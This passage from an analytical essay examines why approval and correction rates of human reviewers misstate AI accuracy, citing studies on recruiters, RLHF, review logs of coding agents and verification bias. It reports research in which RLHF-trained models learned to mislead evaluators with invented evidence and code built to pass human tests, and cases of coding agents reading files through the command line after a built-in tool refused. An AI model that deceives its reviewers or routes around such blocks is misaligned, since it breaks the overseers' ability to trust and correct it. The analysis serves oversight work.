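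Fabrizio Dell'Acqua studied a similar problem in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), an experiment with 181 professional recruiters who assessed job applications with an AI's help. Recruiters with a better AI spent less time and effort on the applications, followed its recommendations more readily and made less accurate assessments than those with a worse AI. Dell'Acqua suggested that an organisation might sometimes prefer a less accurate AI because it keeps people working. The experiment is old by the standards of AI, and a good enough AI would make up for any loss of human effort, but the results show that this loss can cancel out an improvement in the AI.

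### Trust in the wrong error rate

Reviewers also have to guess the error rate. Aerossurance describes a 2012 paper in which Gemma Innes-Jones proposed dropping the word "complacency" and asking instead whether a person misjudged a risk or judged it correctly and accepted it. In the calculation above, misjudging a risk means having the wrong *p*, and accepting it means having a low *L*.

Before a near miss on a British railway in 2015, a team of track workers walked back from a site near Doncaster while trains were still running, and nothing happened. They assumed it would be fine to do the same after lunch, but one safe trip gave them very little evidence about a rare danger. A reviewer who notices nothing wrong in a week of AI outputs likewise has very little evidence about rare errors.

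Suppose the AI's true error rate is still 10%, but reviewers believe a vendor's announcement that it is 5%. They check only as carefully as a 5% rate would justify, so they catch 60% of errors instead of 80%. Corrections fall from 800 to 600 a month, and missed errors double to 400. The fall in corrections seems to confirm the announcement, even though the AI has not changed.

Too much trust does more harm than too little. By Lijo's figures, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses, on every output, 6.7 times the average time needed to find an error. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses 1.4 times that average time. Excessive checking wastes only the reviewer's time, while missed errors keep adding up.

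Lijo tested the effect of a wrong error rate in an experiment with an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings, and some briefs had one wrong figure. The reviewer could look up figures one at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup took three minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

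When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer nearly always checked either all nine figures or none. At an error rate of 2%, it checked none in about three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked all nine in 54% of reviews, and at 10% or higher it checked all nine in every review.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 12 of which were wrong. The reviewer corrected all 12 when it was told the true error rate of 30%. When it was told that the rate was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft and corrected only three. The share of drafts corrected fell from 30% to 7.5%, and someone who saw only that change might have concluded that the drafts had become much better.

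If the rate really had been 3%, checking nothing would have been better than checking everything. A single lookup would have been better than either, though Lijo estimates the gain at less than a minute per draft at a rate of 2% and about four minutes at 5%. The false rate did much more harm than missing that gain would have. Telling the reviewer to treat the claimed rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo cites a similar result from a study of AI code review, where removing misleading information restored detection but warning about it did not.

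The experiment used one AI reviewer that followed the costs in its instructions, so it is not evidence about how people behave. Evidence about people is harder to interpret. Lijo discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo points out that the published data fit two explanations. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have known the risk and cared little about the result of an experiment.

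Justified trust needs evidence from outputs that someone has checked thoroughly. To be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of outputs are wrong, reviewers need to check 149 outputs of the same kind thoroughly and find no errors. Ordinary approvals do not count towards the 149, because reviewers may have checked them less thoroughly if they assumed the AI was good.

### Subtler errors

A catch rate can also fall because the remaining errors are harder to see, even when reviewers work as hard as before. This can happen in two ways, with different consequences for users.

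Suppose the AI makes 700 obvious errors a month, of which reviewers catch 95%, and 300 hidden ones, of which they catch 45%. Reviewers then correct 800 of the 1,000 errors. If a new version makes 400 fewer obvious errors, reviewers catch a smaller share overall, but fewer errors get through. If those 400 errors become hidden instead, the number of missed errors doubles.

| | Obvious errors | Hidden errors | Corrections | Catch rate | Errors missed |
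|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 700 | 300 | 800 | 80% | 200 |
| 400 obvious errors disappear | 300 | 300 | 420 | 70% | 180 |
| 400 obvious errors become hidden | 300 | 700 | 600 | 60% | 400 |

Training can turn obvious errors into hidden ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Because human ratings are expensive, developers usually train against an automatic score that approximates them. A model can raise this score by giving better answers or by giving wrong answers that look better.

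The researchers trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. They used two scores for the answers. One imitated people's judgements of similar answers, and the other imitated general preferences between chatbot replies. They scored each program by whether it passed two simple tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly judged programs with a few simple tests of their own.

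They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. The catch rates below are for questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
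|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Lack of effort doesn't explain the fall. The readers used their full three minutes for both versions. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after the training, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them.

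The errors were different after the training. Before it, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which readers easily noticed. Afterwards it argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Wrong programs written after the training had fewer of the common mistakes that people look for first, and their structure was harder to follow. Some passed every one of the three to five tests a participant wrote, whereas earlier wrong programs typically failed the first. In one example, the later program was more convincing than the earlier one, although it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests and the earlier one passed 58.3%.

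As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the flawed score, rather than training in general, seems to be the cause. The 2024 study used models much weaker than today's, strict time limits and a deliberately crude score for programs, so its numbers are a poor guide to current systems. The mechanism applies more widely. A company that uses its reviewers' approvals to choose between models or prompts is also selecting for whatever reviewers approve, which could include errors they don't notice.

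A more recent experiment by Lijo compared different kinds of error. When the drafter had used another company's figure, the AI reviewer corrected 89% of the errors, averaged over reviews with one to nine lookups. This mistake is easier to spot because the same number appears twice in the draft. For the other kinds, such as swapped digits or a figure from the wrong period, the reviewer corrected between 44% and 67%.

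In the effort calculation, subtler errors mean a larger τ. If τ doubles while the error rate stays at 10%, the best level of effort rises by about 14%, but the catch rate falls from 80% to 60% and missed errors double. Reviewers would work harder and catch fewer errors, much as Wen's programmers did. Asking them for more care would achieve little, so the remedy would be to make checking easier, for example with links to sources or tests they can run.

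### Easier cases and filtered cases

The correction rate also depends on which cases reach the reviewers. Suppose half of the 10,000 monthly outputs concern simple cases, where the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and half concern complex ones, where it is wrong 18% of the time. The AI then makes 1,000 errors, and reviewers who catch 80% of them correct 800. If the mix shifts to 8,125 simple cases and 1,875 complex ones, the AI makes 500 errors and reviewers, still catching 80%, correct 400. These figures match case A, but the AI has not improved on either kind of case, and corrections will rise again if the complex cases return.

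A new group of customers or a seasonal product can change the mix of cases without anyone intending it. An organisation can also change the mix by routing cases differently. For example, if the AI in Utah's prescription pilot passed more of the doubtful requests to a clinician, physicians would probably agree with a larger share of the renewals it did recommend.

The program that runs a software agent has rules that determine which of the agent's actions a person sees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) compares six coding tools. By default, three of the six prompt the user before the agent's file editor changes a file in the project. The tools have between zero and about 150 default rules for commands, and users can add their own. The same agent could therefore have very different approval rates in two tools, or in one tool before and after an update.

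A change in which commands reach the user can raise or lower the rejection rate, even if the agent and the user stay the same. Suppose the 10,000 outputs are commands and the user rejects 800, or 8%. If a new rule automatically blocks 400 of the commands the user would have rejected, the user rejects 400 of the remaining 9,600, or 4.2%. If an allow-list instead lets 5,000 routine commands that the user would have approved run without asking, the user rejects 800 of the remaining 5,000, or 16%.

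An allow-list can also hide errors from reviewers. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that would allow this. In 52 of them, a filter had classified a command by its wording, although the same command can have different effects. For example, attackers have used a permitted command with unusual settings to write files. Reviewers never see such an error, so it counts as neither an approval nor a correction.

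Blocking has a similar weakness. In 77 reports, agents used the command line to do things that the rules on their built-in tools didn't cover, such as reading a file after the built-in tool had refused. After a new blocking rule, rejections might fall because the agent now does the same thing in a form the user doesn't recognise. People chose which cases to publish, so the reports can't show how common this is.

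### Looser standards

A correction rate can fall because the organisation changes what it counts as an error. A team may begin by correcting every awkward sentence in an AI's replies to customers and later decide, perhaps sensibly, that only factual mistakes matter. If 400 of its 800 monthly corrections concerned wording, the correction rate halves when the rule changes, even though the AI has not improved.

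Reviewers' standards can also drift without anyone deciding to change them. For example, reviewers who repeatedly see the same slightly vague answer can stop correcting it if nobody complains. Aerossurance lists acceptance of lower standards among the symptoms that accident reports attribute to complacency. Team members have difficulty noticing drift because they compare today's outputs with those they recently approved. If new reviewers correct noticeably more than experienced ones, standards may have drifted, but the new reviewers may also be making needless changes.

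A written standard with dated changes would at least help a team distinguish deliberate changes in the standard from gradual drift. Without one, the team can't tell whether an output it corrected in January and approved in June was wrong both times.

### Screens that make approval the default

The review screen affects how much a reviewer can find and how much work a correction takes. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks to run an ordinary command to build a program. One of the program's components is malicious, and the build secretly reads the user's login key and changes a settings file. The prompt shows only the build command, so the user can't discover the problem by studying the screen longer.

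When closer inspection finds nothing, the best level of effort in the earlier calculation is zero. A user who approves such prompts by reflex may have learned, correctly, that reading them doesn't help. Moray and Inagaki had this kind of case in mind when they blamed design instead of the operator. The habit becomes dangerous when it carries over to prompts where the text matters, such as a command that deletes a folder.

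The number of approval requests matters too. Zhong and colleagues describe users who face frequent requests and either approve everything or switch the requests off. Some tools run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files those commands can reach. When a command fails there, the tool asks to run it again outside the sandbox. Repeated requests of this kind push users to turn the sandbox off.

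YoloFS holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed what actually happened to the files. Its designers tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual set-up, and users had fewer requests to answer. A team that adopted such a design would replace many small approvals with a few large ones, so its correction rates before and after the switch would measure different things.

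Approval is also usually easier than correction, since a reviewer can approve with one click but may need to write a new version, give a written reason or talk to a colleague to make a correction. In Lijo's version of the calculation, catching an error saves the reviewer only the time a missed error would take up, minus the time needed to repair it. If repair took 300 minutes instead of ten, checking would stop being worthwhile once the error rate fell below about 1.7%, instead of 0.85%, and twice as many errors would get through. A new form on which reviewers must justify every rejection could therefore lower the correction rate as soon as it is introduced.

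## How missed errors distort measured accuracy

If an organisation counts every approved output as correct, its measured accuracy is the approval rate. This measure therefore rises whenever corrections become rarer, whatever the cause. In the running example, it rises from 92% to 96% in all three cases.

Measured accuracy can differ from both the model's true accuracy, which is the share of outputs that are correct before review, and delivered accuracy, which is the share that are correct after reviewers make corrections. The table again assumes that reviewers never change a correct output and that every correction gives the right answer.

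| | Measured accuracy | Model's true accuracy | Delivered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 92% | 90% | 98% |
| Later period, case A | 96% | 95% | 99% |
| Later period, case B | 96% | 90% | 94% |
| Later period, case C | 96% | 92% | 96% |

In case B the model has not changed, so measured accuracy rose only because reviewers missed errors they used to catch. In case C the model's accuracy rose by two points and measured accuracy rose by four, but the accuracy of the output users receive fell by two.

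Measured and delivered accuracy are both 96% in case C, so an audit of what customers received would seem to confirm the records. But the two match only because reviewers happen to catch exactly half the errors, which makes measured accuracy, 1 − *ps*, equal to delivered accuracy, 1 − *p*(1 − *s*). Auditors would see the decline only by comparing this result with an earlier audit, from when delivered accuracy was 98%.

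### The size of the bias

If reviewers also make false corrections, measured accuracy is 1 − *ps* − (1 − *p*)*f*. Subtracting the model's true accuracy, 1 − *p*, gives the bias:

*p*(1 − *s*) − (1 − *p*)*f*

The first term is the share of outputs that are missed errors, which are recorded as correct. The second is the share that are false corrections, which are recorded as errors.

The terms cancel when missed errors and false corrections are equal in number. Reviewers missed 200 errors in the first period. If they had also needlessly changed 200 of the 9,000 sound outputs (*f* = 2.2%), measured accuracy would have been exactly 90%. A stricter threshold for corrections upsets this balance because it increases missed errors and reduces false corrections.

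In the earlier example of a stricter threshold, measured accuracy rose by six points even though the model's true accuracy stayed at 90%. The reviewer at first caught 80% of errors and needlessly changed 5% of sound outputs, which gave a measured accuracy of 87.5%, or 2.5 points too low. With the stricter threshold, the reviewer caught 56% of errors and needlessly changed 1% of sound outputs, which gave a measured accuracy of 93.5%, or 3.5 points too high.

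Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found the same pattern in a randomised experiment. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had prepared the figures, so they knew which were wrong. They scored participants' answers on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. Some participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect.

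Participants who had to type a value made fewer corrections. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so the requirement hardly changed how often they were right. They handled 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% in the other group, and this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. Both groups saw equally accurate figures, but someone judging the AI from a log of approvals would have thought it more accurate in the group that had to type.

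The bias also depends on the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as a valid figure. One correct figure looked wrong to people who didn't know the accounting rules, and only 21% accepted it. Measured accuracy could therefore be too high for one type of output and too low for another.

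Measured accuracy also depends on who does the reviewing. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, so the same AI would have looked more accurate if they had reviewed it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. The participants were crowd workers doing a short, unfamiliar task, and specialists might do better, particularly on errors that required knowledge of the rules.

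### Errors that never enter the record

*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar problem in medical research, called partial verification bias. Researchers measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, such as a biopsy, that establishes who has the disease. Often only some patients have the biopsy, mostly those who tested positive, so many of the patients whose disease the test missed don't appear in the data.

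In AI review, the reviewer's decision corresponds to the test, and a later investigation corresponds to the biopsy. Suppose the organisation investigates only the outputs that reviewers flagged. In the first period it finds 800 errors, all of which reviewers caught, so the measured catch rate is 100%. The measured rate is also 100% in case B, where the real rate is 40%.

Begg and Greenes published a correction for this bias in 1983. It requires that at least some of the patients who tested negative have had the reference standard. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who had a scan for cancer:

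| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Had cancer, among those biopsied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients in each row to everyone in that row. Two-thirds of the 100 patients with abnormal scans is about 67 cancers, and one-eighth of the 400 with normal scans is 50. The scan therefore found about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

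For AI review, let *n*₁ be the number of flagged outputs and *v*₁ the share of investigated flagged outputs that prove wrong, and let *n*₀ and *v*₀ be the same for approved outputs. The corrected catch rate is

*s* = *v*₁*n*₁ / (*v*₁*n*₁ + *v*₀*n*₀)

The correction assumes that within each row, whether someone has a biopsy is unrelated to whether they have the disease. Investigating only the approved outputs that customers complain about would violate this assumption, because customers are more likely to complain about wrong outputs. Suppose customers complain about 40 of the 9,200 approved outputs in the first period, and 30 of these prove wrong. Applying that 75% error rate to all approved outputs would give 6,900 missed errors instead of 200, and a catch rate of about 10% instead of 80%. Investigating a random sample of approved outputs avoids the problem.

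Analysts can relax the assumption by applying the correction separately within groups of similar cases. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, for example, takes account of imaging and clinical findings that influence which patients have a tissue examination. An organisation could likewise group model outputs by type of task. But de Groot and colleagues point out that the data can't show whether some unrecorded reason also influenced which cases were chosen for checking.

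The correction is also unstable when investigations find few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected figure would have been 77%. It would have been 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers conclude that standard corrections are inadequate in this situation. An organisation with a good model and good reviewers would face the same problem.

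A related mistake is to verify flagged and approved outputs in different ways. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of a physical test for ruling out elbow fractures. The researchers planned to X-ray patients with a positive result but only telephone those with a negative one, seven to ten days later. However, 181 patients with a negative result had an X-ray anyway. A correction based on those X-rays put the share of negative results that were correct below both the desired 97% and the figure the study had reported. An organisation makes the same mistake if it has specialists examine flagged outputs but treats the absence of complaints as proof that approved ones were correct.

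### Approved outputs as reference answers

Organisations often test a new model by comparing its answers with stored ones. If the stored answers come from reviewed outputs, errors that reviewers missed become part of the answer key.

Suppose the team in case B uses all 10,000 of its reviewed outputs as reference answers, and each task has one right answer. The old model wrote 9,600 of these answers, so it scores 96% if it repeats its earlier outputs. A new model that makes no mistakes scores 94%, because 600 of the reference answers are wrong. In general, the old model's score equals measured accuracy and the flawless model's score equals delivered accuracy. The flawless model therefore scores lower whenever reviewers caught fewer than half the errors, and the two models would tie in case C.

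Some published answer keys contain far more errors than this one. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42% of the items in two datasets for translating English into formal logic, and correcting them changed models' scores by up to 23 points. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) estimated that at least 27.3% of 1,047 answers in a test of medical calculations were probably wrong.

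*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) uses reference answers written by AI and argues that errors in them affect all models equally, so the models' ranking does not change. This argument is reasonable if the errors are unrelated to the models being tested, but it fails when one of those models wrote the reference answers or suggested answers that people approved.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of such approval. Five people labelled the themes in each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and a label counted if at least three people chose it. Some groups worked without suggestions, and others saw GPT-4's suggested labels. The researchers then scored GPT-4's labels against each group's using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and superfluous labels.

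GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions as text, though its own labels were the same both times. Meta's Llama model rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. The suggestions also changed what an analyst would learn from the conversations, since the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data appeared four times without AI help and 19 times with it. Labelling themes is subjective, so the unaided labels were not necessarily right, and some of the suggestions may have been improvements. Still, GPT-4's score rose by 0.32 because people accepted its suggestions, and a reader could easily have mistaken that gain for skill at the task.

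A model's score can also rise when the reference answers include those of a related model. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, 2026) scores answers to 50 questions in Khmer by their similarity to reference answers from nine models. Including a model's own answers among the references raised its score by up to 0.04, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, and changed the ranks of eight of the 19 models. Scores also rose for other models from the same developers that had written none of the references. Keyword rules, not people, selected the references, and the overall ranking remained fairly stable. But eight changed ranks are enough to matter to a company choosing between two similar models.

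Even corrected outputs can favour the old system, because people usually edit a draft just enough to fix it. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026), a study at Amazon, compared translators' corrections of an older English-to-Hindi system's drafts with the output of a newer model. The corrected text was closer to the old system's draft in 55% of segments and closer to the new model's version in 24%. The researchers then trained the new model in several ways. The version that improved most on quality checks, by 14.9 points according to an AI judge and 13.8 according to professional translators, scored worst on three of four standard measures of similarity to the corrected text. It became somewhat less faithful to the source, so its low scores may partly reflect a real fault, but it also lost points for using everyday words that the company's style guide required.

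The choice of answer key can also change how much an AI appears to help people. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 secondary school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI trained on labels from the same public collection. By the collection's labels, the AI raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images independently and judged 23 of them too ambiguous for a yes or no. On the other 27, accuracy by the graders' key rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis. Most of the apparent benefit had come from the ambiguous images, where the AI steered students towards the collection's labels. The three graders often disagreed, so their key may be no closer to the truth, but the AI's apparent benefit clearly depended on which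 key was used.

### Approvals as training signals

Developers also use reviewers' decisions to train models. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how developers of coding agents extract users' feedback from old interaction logs and use it in later training. If approval counts as a reward, training rewards a share of wrong outputs equal to 1 − *s*. That share is 20% in the first period and 60% in case B, where training would reward more errors than it penalised.

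Training on approvals rewards the errors that reviewers miss, and reviewers miss some kinds more often than others. With reviewers like those in the emissions experiment, training would usually penalise mistyped digits and reward figures that broke the accounting rules. Suppose training removes half of the errors that reviewers catch and none of those they miss. Corrections fall from 800 to 400 and measured accuracy rises from 92% to 96%, but the number of errors that reach users stays at 200.

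Automated approval also misses errors. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined a random sample of 300 code changes that had passed the tests used as a reward in training. At least 87 (29%) were wrong, and 116 remained undetermined.

Training on corrections doesn't fully solve the problem. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) found that teaching a translation model to imitate corrected translations also made it more likely to produce the faulty originals, even though it wasn't trained on them. Training it to prefer each correction to the original widened the gap in likelihood between the two.

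### Rules that reduce review

A rule that halves review once corrections fall below 5% would apply in all three cases. Reviewers would then check a random half of the outputs as carefully as before and make 200 corrections a month instead of 400.

| | Errors before review | Missed before the rule | Missed after the rule | Delivered accuracy after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 500 | 100 | 300 | 97% |
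| Case B | 1,000 | 600 | 800 | 92% |
| Case C | 800 | 400 | 600 | 94% |

Even in case A, where the model really improved, users now receive more than the 200 errors they received in the first period. The saving in reviewers' time may justify the increase, but the organisation should make that trade-off knowingly. The records don't show the increase, because the correction rate among outputs that people still review stays at 4%.

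The rule also makes inattentive teams more likely to qualify for reduced review. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a team that catches 95% of the errors has a correction rate of 9.5% and keeps full review. A team that catches fewer than half of them has a correction rate below 5% and qualifies for reduced review.

### More outputs, more missed errors

Even an accurate rate does not show changes in volume. With *V* outputs a month, reviewers miss *Vp*(1 − *s*) errors, and *Flow-by-Flow* points out that an organisation sees and can respond to only the other *Vps*.

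The number of missed errors falls only if *p*(1 − *s*), the share of outputs that are missed errors, shrinks by a larger factor than volume grows. In case A this share halves, from 2% to 1%, so the number of missed errors rises if volume more than doubles. Applications to the Japan Patent Office grew by more than that in December 2025, to about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. After such a jump, the share would have to fall by about 63% to keep the number of missed errors constant.

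Whether the error rate or the number of errors matters more depends on the decision. A customer with one question cares about the rate. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that where errors can cause severe or irreversible harm, the absolute number of failures should set the limit. The number alone can also mislead, because the extra outputs may replace work in which people would have made more mistakes.

Higher volume can also lower the catch rate if the number of reviewers stays the same. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

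Suppose the volume in case A triples to 30,000 outputs a month, and the hurried reviewers catch 60% of errors instead of 80%. The model makes 1,500 errors, of which reviewers correct 900 and miss 600. Measured accuracy rises to 97%, its highest level yet. Delivered accuracy is 98%, the same as in the first period, but three times as many errors reach users because the volume has tripled.

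## What review logs can show: the case of AI-written code

Software projects keep unusually complete records of review. On GitHub, a website where people develop code together, someone who wants to change a program opens a pull request containing the proposed change. Other people comment on it, approve it or ask for changes, and someone with permission merges it into the program. The site records who took each action and when. Coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin now open pull requests too, so researchers can follow the same reviewers for months as they judge AI-written code.

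Yu and colleagues did this with public records from January to July 2025. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. When they sorted the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience, the rate rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last. Both results describe the same trend, but the second compares only the first and last groups.

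Requests for changes halved, from 11.2% of reviews in the first group to 5.6% in the last, much as corrections halve in the running example. But most reviews only left comments, 61% in the first group and 52% in the last. The drop in comment-only reviews therefore accounts for about nine of the 14.5 percentage points by which approvals rose. GitHub lets a person review the same pull request several times, so someone who comments once and then approves has an approval rate of 50%, compared with 100% for someone who approves straight away. If pull requests needed fewer rounds of discussion, the approval rate would rise even if reviewers accepted the same ones in the end.

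About half the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change. The typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so a single decision could move the approval rate in one half of that person's reviews by about 12 points. The data can support a claim about the group, but not about which individuals had become less careful.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more, a growing workload may have pushed them towards approval, or they may have begun to approve out of habit. The researchers favour habit, mainly because comments became rarer as approvals rose, though they accept that the code may have improved.

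### Experience, size, agents and human code

To separate experience from calendar date, the researchers predicted each reviewer's approvals from the number of agent pull requests the person had already reviewed and the date. They could do this for 343 reviewers. The coefficient for experience averaged +0.11 and was positive for 65% of reviewers. The coefficient for date averaged −0.007 and was positive for 46%. Yu and colleagues conclude that approvals rose with each person's experience and not because of a general change over time.

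This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each reviewer's experience increases with the date, so the statistical model can separate the two effects only where the reviewer's pace varied, and 17 reviews provide little such variation. The two coefficients may also have different units. If the second is per day, it adds up to −0.7 over 100 days, enough to lower an approval rate of 30% to about 18%. Agents also tend to improve in steps, when developers release new versions, and a linear date term fits that pattern poorly.

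Even if reviewers do approve more as they gain experience, the cause need not be habituation. The person reviewing an agent's code sometimes also gave it the task, and with practice people may choose more suitable tasks and explain them better. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool, Claude Code. Sessions by people who seemed to be novices at the task reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people at an intermediate level or above. Expertise here meant knowledge of the task rather than practice with the tool, but Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report also found that longer-standing users were more likely to get successful responses. If an agent makes fewer errors as its reviewer learns to use it, the reviewer would be right to approve more of its work.

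Yu and colleagues' second control was size. The median number of changed lines stayed flat, so they infer that the pull requests did not get easier. But size is a poor guide to difficulty, since forty changed lines might correct a manual or rewrite how a program checks passwords. The kind of work people give to agents can also change quickly. Anthropic reports that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months.

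Yu and colleagues also compared agents. Among people who had reviewed more than one, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex (9.4 points), Copilot (9.8) and Devin (8.7). They take this as a sign that the reviewers changed, because one agent's improvement would not raise approval of the others. But all the main agents received updates during 2025, and similar improvements in each would also raise approval of them all. The comparison also uses only 75 reviewer-agent pairs. Across all the repeat reviewers, the rise was clear only for Copilot, at 9.1 points. For Devin it was 3.8 points, with a confidence interval that included zero, and for Codex and Cursor the data were too sparse to tell.

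The last control was human-written code from the same projects. Reviewers approved 37.8% of it in January and 29.1% in June, while approval of agent code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. If reviewers had become more lenient in general, approval of human code should have risen too, so the comparison counts against that explanation. Better agent code would produce this divergence, but so would developers giving more of their easy tasks to agents and keeping the hard ones, even if no model or reviewer had changed.

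The comparison with human code is also somewhat at odds with the comparison between agents. Yu and colleagues call the rise "agent-specific" because it did not extend to human code, and "reviewer-general" because it extended across agents. These labels can both be true if people develop a habit of trusting AI-written code in general. But improvement across all the agents would explain both results at least as well, without any change in the reviewers.

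### Fewer comments and longer delays

The number of comments on specific lines of code fell 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first experience group to 0.79 in the last. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a rank correlation of −0.56). Yu and colleagues argue that the fall in comments suggests less effort, because reviewers who had only come to trust the agents for good reason would have approved more but inspected the code as closely as before.

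But even a reviewer who reads every line will find less to comment on when the code is better. A reviewer whose trust is justified may also sensibly read less, as in the earlier calculation of how much checking is worthwhile.

The fall in comments may not be separate evidence from the rise in approvals, because a reviewer who approves a change often has nothing to add, while one who asks for changes has to explain what is wrong. If approvals had no line comments at all, the other 72% of reviews in the first group must have averaged 1.40 comments each. If they kept that average, the rise in approvals alone would have lowered the overall figure from 1.01 to 0.81 comments per review, which is almost the whole of the observed fall. Real approvals sometimes include comments, so the true contribution is probably smaller, but some correlation between approving more and commenting less is inevitable.

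High comment counts are hard to interpret too. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those written by people. It suggests that reviewers may have needed clarification, discussed other approaches or found problems, and only finding problems would count as catching an error.

Comments can also become rarer because reviewers have more code to review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a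 human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Yet the median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of approvals without a comment doubled. An analyst who looked only at comments per review would have concluded that reviewers were putting in less effort, even though they were writing as many commented reviews as before.

That is still a problem for oversight, because reviewers gave a considered response to a smaller share of the code. But the remedy is different from the one for habituation. The company could hire more reviewers or send them fewer pull requests, whereas reminding them to pay attention would not give them more time.

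Yu and colleagues also measure delay. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in reviewers' earlier half to 13.5 hours in their later half. They suggest that pull requests waited longer in the queue while reviewers spent less time reading. Waits may well have grown, but nobody measured reading time, and a review that arrives after 13 hours may have taken two minutes or two hours. A second review of the same pull request also necessarily comes later than the first. Delay and approval were almost unrelated (the correlation was +0.08, which could easily be chance).

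Even a detailed breakdown of delay leaves this gap. He and colleagues divided the time into writing the code, waiting for the first human review, and getting from that review to the merge. The last period was about 20% longer for AI-written pull requests, but it includes time when the author was making changes or everyone was asleep. Total delay can also fall because more code gets no substantive human review. At this company, that made the slowest tenth of pull requests faster again in 2026, while those that did receive such a review remained slower than before the surge.

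### The language of comments

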